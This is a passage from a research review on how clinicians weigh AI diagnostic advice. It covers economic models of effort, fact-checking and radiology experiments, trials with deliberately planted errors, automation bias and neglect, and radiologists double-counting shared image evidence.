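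Suppose 10 of every 100 patients with chest pain have a clot. Software correctly rules out a clot in 80 of them and flags the other 20, including all 10 with a clot. A very busy doctor, with a λ of about 0.72, examines patients closely only if their risk is between 20% and 80%. Without the software, every patient's risk is 10%, so the doctor examines nobody closely and misses all 10 clots. With the software, each flagged patient's risk is 50%, so the doctor examines all 20 closely. Missed clots fall from 10 to 2, but false positives rise from 0 to 2. The software has increased the doctor's effort and cut total errors from 10 to 4.

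A doctor with more time, and a λ of about 0.34, has a range from 5% to 95%. Without the software, this doctor takes some care over all 100 patients. With it, the doctor examines the 20 flagged patients closely and ignores the rest. Total attention falls by about a fifth, whereas the same software raises the other doctor's effort.

Boyacı and colleagues prove that these patterns hold more generally. In their model, the machine always improves overall accuracy, though it can increase one type of error, such as false positives. Even a highly accurate machine can make people work harder when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

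Their rational-inattention model and Dell'Acqua's model make different predictions about accuracy because they describe effort differently. Dell'Acqua's recruiter can become certain about a candidate by investigating, so every candidate left uninvestigated carries a risk of error that effort would have removed. In the rational-inattention model, when both kinds of error are equally bad, people stop looking only once they are at least as sure as a closer look would have made them. Which model fits a clinic better depends on the task. A scan that settles whether a patient has a clot resembles Dell'Acqua's model, while searching a mammogram for faint abnormalities is closer to the rational-inattention model.

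### An experiment on fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, do not have to choose between models of effort. They measure V(x), the share of cases people judge correctly when shown a machine's estimate that the probability of "true" is x. V(x) already includes the effects of reduced effort, distrust and overconfidence, so a designer does not need to know which of them is present. Economists call such a quantity a sufficient statistic.

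The designer compares V(x), people's accuracy when they see the output x, with the machine's own accuracy, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. If the machine's output is 0.9, for example, answering "true" would be right 90% of the time. The designer should let people decide where they are more accurate than the machine, and let the machine decide alone where they are less accurate. The shape of V(x) determines how much of the machine's output people should see. If the designer blurs two outputs, 0.5 and 0.9, into a single message of 0.7, people's accuracy becomes V(0.7) instead of the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9). If the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, the average is higher and the designer should show exact probabilities. A machine that strongly crowds out effort could give the curve another shape, and Agarwal and colleagues show that hiding some of its outputs would then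 be better.

The method assumes that accuracy depends only on x, which means people are equally accurate whether they see 0.7 or learn that the machine's estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. This assumption usually fails when the person and the machine rely on the same evidence, as a radiologist and image-reading software often do.

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. They saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o alone, but who was more accurate depended on the probability shown. When it was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while GPT-4o alone would have done no better than chance. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better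 to follow it.

Participants also worked less when the machine was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the machine gave a probability of 1 than when it gave 0.5. Although they checked less, they still deferred too little and gave their own impressions too much weight. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the under-response mainly to overconfidence. They estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting distrust of the machine. An earlier experiment with radiologists had instead pointed to distrust. The reduction in effort did little damage overall, and made people's own information noticeably worse only when the machine rated a statement very likely to be false.

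In September 2024 the researchers tested five designs on new participants.

| Design | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without the machine | 68.9% |
| People decide and see its exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| Machine decides when confident; people decide the rest without its output | 74.7% |
| Machine decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

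Their method had identified the last design as best. Almost all of its advantage came from dividing up the cases. Showing people the machine's probability on the uncertain statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. When people had to make every decision, as they do in most of medicine, the machine's output raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. The best design would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and beat the machine alone by 0.4 points. If people saw Sol's probability and made every decision themselves, accuracy would be 83.0%, about three points lower than if Sol decided alone. These estimates assume that people would respond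 to Sol's probabilities as participants in 2024 responded to GPT-4o's.

The participants were also amateurs who judged isolated facts and had no contextual information like the swollen leg, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much such information could add for a clinician.

### Reputation and liability

Clinicians may care about how a decision looks to others, whereas the models so far assume that people care only about being right and saving effort. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) model a doctor who disagrees with an AI for one of two reasons. Either the AI has detected something the doctor overlooked, such as a shadow on an X-ray (an attention difference), or both have detected the shadow but interpreted it differently (a comprehension difference).

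Doctors can easily admit that they overlooked a shadow. Accepting the AI's interpretation is harder because it means admitting that the AI has better judgement, so a rational doctor does so only if their own skill at interpretation is poor enough. Skilled doctors therefore often keep their own answer, and less skilled doctors who want to appear skilled may do the same, even when the AI is right.

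In Li and colleagues' model, a doctor who gets advice without reasons has to allow for the possibility that the AI noticed something they missed, which makes the advice easier to accept. Skilled doctors then follow it more often, and following it is less embarrassing for everyone else. Unexplained advice can also lead to more checking, since the doctor cannot settle a disagreement with the AI by reading its reasons and may order another test. If that is right, the FDA's recommendation that software show the basis for its advice could sometimes reduce the effort clinicians put into a case. These results apply to a doctor who updates beliefs perfectly, and a real doctor might ignore advice that comes without reasons.

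Liability can push doctors toward or away from the machine's advice, depending on which mistakes the law or the hospital punishes more. Suppose the penalty for an error is 10 units if the doctor followed the machine but 20 if they overruled it, because the record shows that they ignored a warning. A doctor who is 60% sure of their own answer faces an expected penalty of 8 units for keeping it (0.4 × 20) and 6 for following the machine (0.6 × 10), so they will follow advice that they think is probably wrong.

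The opposite penalty, on errors made by following the machine, can lead clinicians to keep their own answer too often. In the 30 disagreements described earlier, the machine is right twice as often as the clinician. If the penalty for an error made by following it is more than twice the penalty for any other error, the clinician does better to keep their own answer every time. Raising the penalty for both kinds of error makes a second look more worthwhile. If every error carried a penalty of 20 units instead of 10, the clinician with c = 2 would look again after a disagreement instead of deferring.

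### Predictions that clinical studies can test

The second-look rule predicts that clinicians spend the least time rechecking their answers when the machine agrees, more when they get no advice, and the most when the machine disagrees. A study in which clinicians answer before seeing the machine's judgement can test this if it includes a control group that reviews its answers without advice.

The rational-inattention model is harder to test because it allows effort to rise or fall, and nobody can directly observe how burdensome a clinician finds close attention. Researchers can therefore fit it to almost any single result after the fact. A study could test it by randomly varying both the aid and the number of cases per hour, since the model predicts that an aid can increase scrutiny among the busiest clinicians while reducing it among those with time to spare.

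Testing whether more accurate machines reduce human effort requires at least two levels of machine accuracy and a group with no machine. Without the no-machine group, Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better tool would have appeared to have reduced their effort.

Researchers could test the reputation motive by randomly varying whether colleagues can see that a doctor changed an answer after the machine disagreed. If reputation matters, doctors should accept correct advice more often in private.

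Hospitals whose software displays a probability could estimate V(x) from their own records. But they often learn the true diagnosis only for patients whose doctor ordered a further test, and doctors are more likely to order one when the software shows a high risk. Errors would therefore be hardest to find among patients the software rates as low-risk, for whom the theories predict doctors will make the least effort.

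## Experiments in which the machine's advice is sometimes wrong

Researchers who plant errors in the software's advice know which advice is wrong, but a hospital may never learn that its software was wrong about a particular patient.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran such an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. Half had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

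Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

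The second group's averages cover vignettes with both sound and flawed recommendations. If this group did as well as the first on the three vignettes with sound advice, its top choice was right in about 62% of the vignettes with planted errors, and the wrong advice lowered accuracy on those by about 29 percentage points. Some physicians who got these vignettes right may not have opened the recommendation.

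No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial by the same team, in which physicians with similar training scored 71.4% when they could consult a language model and 42.6% with only conventional resources. By the same calculation as before, physicians in the later trial had a reasoning score of about 62% on the vignettes with planted errors. That is well above 42.6%, which suggests that flawed advice may not be worse than none, but the two trials tested different physicians and may have used different cases.

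### Would a colleague's mistake mislead them too?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from a human colleague also misleads physicians, so the result may have little to do with machines. They also objected that how a physician should respond to advice depends on how accurate the physician is compared with the machine.

The second objection has some merit here. In the group's earlier trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, and therefore about 40 points higher than the physicians who did not. A physician who knew this would have had good reason to follow the model and no reason to expect errors in half the vignettes. The lower score alone therefore does not establish automation bias.

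In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already tested the first objection. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Participants in both groups read that the source performed as well as experts. Each participant received wrong advice on two of the eight cases.

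The radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other doctors were about 38 points less accurate. Labelling the advice as coming from a machine made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either group, though the difference came close to significance among the non-radiologists (p = 0.08). Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed it came from a machine, but this did not change how well they diagnosed. Surveys of how much clinicians trust AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they use its advice.

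These results support Zwaan and colleagues. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to accept expert advice. The label can matter in other settings, though. The palliative care clinicians in Bruun and colleagues' trial gave more weight to estimates when they believed an algorithm had produced them. The way doctors get advice from colleagues also tends to differ from the way they get it from a machine. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss the answer.

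The scores in this experiment measure agreement with the advice more directly than they measure diagnostic skill. Participants said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, anyone who rejected it counted as correct, even if they then proposed another wrong diagnosis. A participant who accepted all eight suggestions without opening an X-ray would have scored 75%.

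Gaube and colleagues also identified a group of "susceptible" doctors, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the others, who followed both wrong suggestions. With only two wrong cases per person, chance could produce a similar pattern. The radiologists rejected about half of the wrong suggestions. If each had had an even chance of rejecting each one, 25% would have followed both and 25% would have rejected both. The actual figures were both 28%, which is little evidence that radiologists differ consistently in how readily they follow wrong advice.

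### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes of a patient's acute respiratory failure. On two initial vignettes without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three vignettes with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Compared with their accuracy without AI, clinicians did 2.9 points better with the standard model and 11.3 points worse with the biased one.

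Some of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. For the biased models, these highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.3-point improvement over the biased model without explanations could easily be due to chance. The highlighting showed which features the model had used, but clinicians had to work out for themselves that this made its diagnosis unreliable, and regulators who ask for explanations are counting on them to do so.

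An unaided group can also show that the cases hardest for the machine are hard for doctors too. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, gave 22 physicians in Japan two minutes for each of 16 vignettes. Half the physicians also had an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the list included the right diagnosis in eight and omitted it in the other eight.

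| Cases | Physicians right without the list | Physicians right with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 72.7% | 84.1% |
| Right diagnosis missing from the list | 38.6% | 30.7% |

Physicians with the list did 53 points worse when it omitted the right diagnosis. Those cases were also harder for physicians who never saw the list, who did 34 points worse on them, so the 53-point gap overstates how much the list misled physicians. The list itself appears to have lowered accuracy by about 8 points where it was wrong and raised it by about 11 where it was right, and neither difference was statistically significant. Gaube and colleagues avoided this difference in case difficulty by randomly varying which X-rays came with wrong advice, but their 40-point gap still combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice.

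Physicians' agreement with the machine also needs to be compared with a control group's. In a follow-up analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada's group found that 70.2% of the diagnoses written by physicians with the AI's list appeared on it, compared with 55.1% of those written by physicians who had never seen it.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, brought this comparison closer to a real consultation. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by GPT-4o. In 140 of them, the doctor could see a copilot, software that followed the conversation and continually displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the copilot ran in the background,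 hidden from the doctor. The researchers chose difficult cases rather than planting errors, and the copilot's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations.

Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. When the copilot was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the doctor could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when the suggestion was hidden. So doctors would probably have made many of the matching errors anyway. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points suggests that doctors relied too much on the copilot, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, so there may have been no such effect.

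When the copilot's suggestion was correct, doctors' first diagnoses matched it in 47 of 73 consultations (64%) if it was hidden and 73 of 89 (82%) if it was visible. Showing the suggestion raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 16 when it was wrong. But agreement had less room to rise when the suggestion was right, because doctors already agreed with most correct suggestions without seeing them. In cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with the copilot, doctors seem to have moved towards it about half the time when it was right and just over a quarter of the time when it was wrong. These are crude estimates from small numbers, but they suggest that doctors had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad.

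The copilot probably helps doctors less in ordinary practice than it did in the study, because the study's doctors could not use reference works or the internet in either condition. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot.

### Experience as protection

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI suggested a category for each image. It was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

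| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that placed an image in too high a category. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. But even this group chose the wrong category more often than the right one after a wrong suggestion. The experiment had no unaided readings, so some of the drop in accuracy after wrong suggestions could be because those images were harder.

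The Japanese trial found a similar pattern. Interns gave only wrong diagnoses from the AI's list in 25.0% of their answers, compared with 12.5% for residents and 9.4% for attending physicians. Most residents and attending physicians said they had formed their own diagnoses before checking the list, whereas most interns had turned to it soon after reading the case. Experienced doctors may therefore resist wrong advice partly because they already have their own view, but the only evidence for this is what participants told the researchers.

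### When clinicians reject good advice

Studies of planted errors focus on bad advice that clinicians accept, but clinicians also reject good advice. They did both with the diagnostic software of the 1990s. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) asked 216 faculty physicians, residents and medical students to list possible diagnoses for difficult cases, first alone and then with one of two programs. The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before they used the software and 45.4% afterwards.

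This modest gain is the net result of larger changes in both directions. Participants added the right diagnosis in 232 cases, about 20% of those where they had first missed it, and dropped it in 117, about 15% of those where they had first included it. No control group reconsidered the cases without software, so some of these changes may have come from reconsideration alone.

Language models are far more accurate than those programs, yet early access to them did not necessarily help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All had conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had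 used GPT-4, so the small difference was not simply due to physicians leaving it unopened.

Automation neglect may not explain the whole gap. The researchers had repeatedly refined the prompt that produced the 92% score, whereas the physicians wrote their own. Goh and colleagues suggest that this difference matters because a language model's answer depends heavily on how people word the question. Some physicians who appear to have rejected a better answer from the model may therefore never have seen it.

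*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by showing clinicians fixed suggestions from GPT-5. Its 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, worked on complex kidney cases. Those in the AI group had the right diagnosis among their top three in 25.4% of cases before they saw the suggestion and 57.5% afterwards. GPT-5 alone achieved 77.1%. In 178 cases the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the clinician corrected the answer in only 85 of them (47.8%). Prompting cannot explain the other 93 cases, because the clinicians had been shown the right answer.

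In this trial, only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers in the AI group, including those GPT-5 agreed with, so the figure does not measure how often clinicians resisted wrong advice. There were also few initially correct answers for wrong advice to change.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review, concluded that AI had not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but that conclusion rests on Goh and colleagues' trial alone. The copilot study and the kidney trial both found gains, though their control groups had no other reference sources. The earlier Pakistani trial found a larger gain over physicians who did have such sources.

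### How the same habit produces both errors

Clinicians often cannot tell good advice from bad, so they can reject much of the good advice and accept much of the bad. Suppose a clinician and a machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the clinician accepts the machine's answer half the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the machine is right in 80 of the cases, the clinician rejects 40 correct answers and accepts 10 wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at the 20 cases where the machine was wrong would report that it misled the clinician in half of them, even though the clinician would do better to follow it more often.

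If the researcher then planted errors so that the machine was right in only 20 of the 100 disagreements, the same habit would lead the clinician to reject 10 correct answers and accept 40 wrong ones. The clinician would have gone from relying on the machine too little to relying on it too much without changing their behaviour.

Most clinicians are probably more selective than this. They can keep an answer when they feel sure of it and accept advice when they feel unsure. The doctors in Gaube and colleagues' study felt less confident about diagnoses based on wrong advice. But confidence is an imperfect guide, because a clinician can be sure of a wrong answer and reject a useful correction, or be unsure of a right answer and give it up.

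A general warning to distrust the machine could therefore prevent some errors and cause others. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by Qazi's group, tests a more selective approach that aims to match physicians' scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation.

### When errors are more common than in practice

The advice was wrong in a quarter of Gaube and colleagues' cases, 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set and half of the vignettes for Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice group. The average effect of an aid depends heavily on how many errors the researchers chose to include. If e is the share of cases with bad advice,

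average effect = (1 − e) × gain from good advice − e × loss from bad advice

Jabbour and colleagues measured a gain of 2.9 points with the standard model and a loss of 11.3 points with the biased one, when neither model gave explanations. The table applies these figures to different mixtures of the two models.

| Share of cases with the biased model | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | −4.2 points |
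| 30% | −1.4 points |
| 20% | +0.1 points |
| 10% | +1.5 points |
| 5% | +2.2 points |

The aid would lower average accuracy with the experiment's mix of good and bad advice, but raise it if bad advice were rare. The average effect in the trial in Pakistan also depends on how often the advice is wrong. If a wrong recommendation lowers accuracy by 29 points in the cases where it appears, errors in 5% of cases would lower average accuracy by about 1.5 points compared with an aid that never erred.

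These calculations assume that clinicians respond to each piece of advice in the same way however often the machine is wrong. But people grow less vigilant when errors are rare, so experiments with planted errors could understate the damage each error does when errors are rare. If the loss from bad advice were twice as large when only 5% of cases had it, the average gain in the table would shrink from 2.2 to 1.6 points. Frequent errors may also make participants suspicious of good advice, in which case the experiments understate its benefit too.

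The choice of cases also affects how much harm wrong advice can do. A machine's real errors may fall mostly on patients whom doctors also find hard to diagnose, as they did in the Japanese trial. Clinicians are less likely to be right alone in such cases, so wrong advice can do less harm there than an error planted in an easier case.

A low average error rate can also hide a serious problem for one group of patients. Suppose a model is biased only for people over 80, who make up 5% of a hospital's patients. On Jabbour and colleagues' figures, overall accuracy would rise by about two points, but accuracy for this group would fall by eleven.

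## Experiments on whether clinicians keep using what the machine cannot see

Clinicians can catch a machine's mistake by using facts the machine lacks, such as the swollen leg in the chest pain example. They may catch fewer mistakes if they use those facts less after seeing the machine's answer. To test whether this happens, researchers have to vary whether clinicians see the machine's answer and, separately, whether they see the facts it lacks.

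In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. Depending on the condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with a machine's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The team first circulated the results in 2023 and revised the paper in August 2026.

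The machine was CheXpert, software that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only the patient's X-ray. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient's history includes a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely cause, but cancer becomes more likely without one. The radiologists knew that the software used only the image.

For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudiness in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. To judge accuracy, the researchers had five chest specialists at Mount Sinai read every X-ray with the patient's history, and counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

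Most of the radiologists (159) never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read 60 patients in all four conditions, with a washout of at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read 50 patients first without the machine and then with it.

### What the history and the machine added

The table shows the average gap between the probability a radiologist gave for an abnormality and the specialists' verdict, which counts as 1 if they found the abnormality and 0 if they did not. A smaller gap is better.

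| What the radiologist saw | Average gap | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 154 |
| X-ray and machine | 0.229 | 160 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 | 162 |
| X-ray, machine and history | 0.221 | 167 |

The patient's history reduced the gap by 4%, a small but statistically significant improvement. Seeing the machine's probabilities made no detectable difference to the gap on average, although the machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did respond to those probabilities, moving their own about 18% closer to them.

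The machine's average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Compared with radiologists working without it, those who saw its output agreed with the specialists more often when it gave a finding a very low probability, and less often when its probability was in the middle of the scale. It improved the assessments of radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. About 48% of radiologists improved with it.

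Radiologists took about 6 seconds longer per patient with the machine and 8 seconds longer with the history, so there is no sign that the machine reduced their overall effort. But they must have spent some of the 6 seconds reading the probabilities. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, also found longer times with the machine, and points out that entering an answer takes time even when a clinician leaves the machine's answer unchanged. In the original experiment, the researchers paid some radiologists a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference to their accuracy or speed.

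### The Bayesian benchmark

Extra information cannot make a person who reasons perfectly from correct beliefs do worse on average, because they can always ignore it. The radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain predictions, so they must have made a mistake in combining the machine's evidence with their own. To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian benchmark, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same evidence.

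The ideal reasoner starts with the odds of the finding given the radiologist's own evidence, which is the X-ray and, if available, the history. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. The reasoner then calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the machine's output is if the finding is present than if it is absent. This ratio must be calculated among patients whom the radiologist would have rated the same way without the machine. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so if the ratio is 1, the machine's output doesn't change them.

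Real radiologists may give either kind of evidence too much or too little weight, so the researchers fitted this equation to their answers:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both the machine's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1). A radiologist shows automation bias if b is larger than d, and automation neglect if b is smaller. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave their own evidence nearly full weight and the machine's only about a quarter.

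Giving the machine's judgement too little weight cannot explain the harm. If radiologists give their own evidence full weight and adjust their judgement in the right direction but not far enough, they still end up closer to the ideal answer than if they had not adjusted it. If they adjust it enough to change a decision, the ideal reasoner would have changed that decision too.

The harm comes from how the radiologists worked out the likelihood ratio. They responded to the machine's judgement as if it were independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect.

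Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity. A radiologist sees a faint haze and puts the probability at 30%. The machine also gives 30%, based only on the same haze, so the right answer is still 30%. Taken alone, the machine's output would raise the odds from 3 to 17 to 3 to 7, a factor of 17/7, or about 2.4. A radiologist who multiplied their own odds of 3 to 7 by that factor would count the haze twice and arrive at 51%.

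With the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the radiologist would arrive at about 37%. Even this smaller error can do harm. Judging by their recommendations, the typical radiologist in the study considered a false negative about twice as bad as a false positive, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of roughly one-third. Of 100 patients like this one, 30 have an opacity. With an estimate of 30%, the radiologist follows up none of the 100 and misses all 30 opacities. With an estimate of 37%, the radiologist follows up everyone, including the 70 who have no opacity. If a false positive counts as one unit of harm and a false negative as two, the error raises the total harm from 60 units to 70.

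Double counting can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. If the machine had given 20%, its output would have looked like evidence for an opacity because it was above the usual 15%. But if patients with such a haze and a real opacity usually score higher than 20%, the output should have lowered the radiologist's estimate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares this experiment with a newer one on how people respond to AI recommendations, notes that contradiction is harder to define when advice is a precise probability.

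The researchers estimate that double counting pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in these the machine increased the average gap by 0.042. In another 52.4%, double counting pointed them in the right direction but exaggerated the strength of the evidence, and the machine increased the gap by 0.032. In the remaining 25.1%, treating the machine's evidence as independent of their own did not overstate it, and the machine reduced the gap by 0.095.

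The evidence for double counting is fairly strong. The equation fits the radiologists' answers much better if it ignores the overlap between the two readings than if it allows for it. When the machine's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The version that ignores the overlap also predicts this increase, while the alternatives predict a decrease.

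The finding that radiologists underweighted the machine is less secure. After the researchers adjusted the radiologists' own probabilities to match how often the specialists confirmed each finding, the weights became almost equal, at 0.60 for the machine and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence. Double counting still gave the best fit. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. They leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the machine.

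### Crowding out the clinical history

In the averages above, the history reduced the gap by almost as much with the machine (0.008) as without it (0.009). This might mean that radiologists kept using what the machine could not see, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. The margin of error is wide enough that the machine could have cancelled the history's whole benefit or nearly doubled it.

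*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, looks at the cases in which a patient's clinical history should matter most. It too uses an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with varying access to machine predictions and clinical history. Without the predictions, the history brought radiologists closer to a fully informed benchmark, and did so most where its measured value was greatest. With the predictions, this relationship reversed, and radiologists who had both ended up farther from the benchmark in those same cases.

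It is rational for the patient's history to lose some influence if the machine lets a radiologist extract more from the image. The image may also contain traces of the history. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) gives the example of a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray and shows that doctors are already treating a collapsed lung. Software that recognises the drain therefore has some of the information in the patient's notes.

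The INSEAD researchers calculated that the value radiologists drew from the history fell about 2.6 times as much as such reweighting could justify. This excess fall appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and among all but the most skilled radiologists. It could be harmful, because *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* found that X-ray software performs worse on patients whose earlier records already suggest a high risk.

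The researchers conclude that the machine changed what radiologists attended to but did not reduce their effort. Radiologists engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the machine's. The reading times in Agarwal and colleagues' study are compatible with this. Adding both the machine and the history lengthened a reading by 13 seconds, close to the 14 seconds expected from summing their separate effects, so radiologists did not save time overall. But total reading time does not show how radiologists divided that time between the image, the history and the machine's output. Eye tracking can record this more directly.

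Such a finding may reflect regression to the mean. The history will appear to help greatly on some cases only because the radiologists who read them with it happened to do unusually well. Other radiologists who read the same cases with the machine would then tend to do worse, even if the machine had not distracted them. To rule this out, researchers need to measure the value of the history on one set of readings and the effect of the machine on another.

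The two papers may also rest on the same experiment. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) made the readings of the 227 radiologists public, and several teams have since reanalysed them. INSEAD's summary of its working paper describes the same combination of conditions but gives no source for the data. Unless the readings turn out to be new, the working paper is best understood as a closer look at the same experiment, not as independent confirmation.

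### Underweighting the machine and neglecting the history

The radiologists gave the machine too little weight and also let it displace the history. These errors can occur together because they affect different stages of a judgement. Suppose a radiologist would put the probability of pneumonia at 10%, and the machine gives 30%. The radiologist looks at the image again and moves only to 14%, although a larger move was justified. Because the machine's number drew attention back to the image, the radiologist also skims the notes and misses the persistent cough, which would have raised the estimate further.

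The estimated weights cannot fully separate these errors. Agarwal and colleagues infer a radiologist's own evidence from readings without the machine. If radiologists take in less of the history with the machine, they have less evidence of their own than the calculation assumes. Part of the difference between 0.88 and 1 could then reflect facts they never took in rather than facts they discounted. But the weight was 1.07 across all the findings that CheXpert scores, so there is no sign of a general loss of evidence.

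### Agreement with experts or confirmed disease

In this experiment, accuracy means agreement with five specialists, who can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues chose this standard because many chest conditions have no definitive test. For instance, only imaging can show that a heart is enlarged without surgery or an autopsy. When a test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. The researchers argue that patients would benefit on average if diagnoses came closer to the shared opinion of several experienced specialists.

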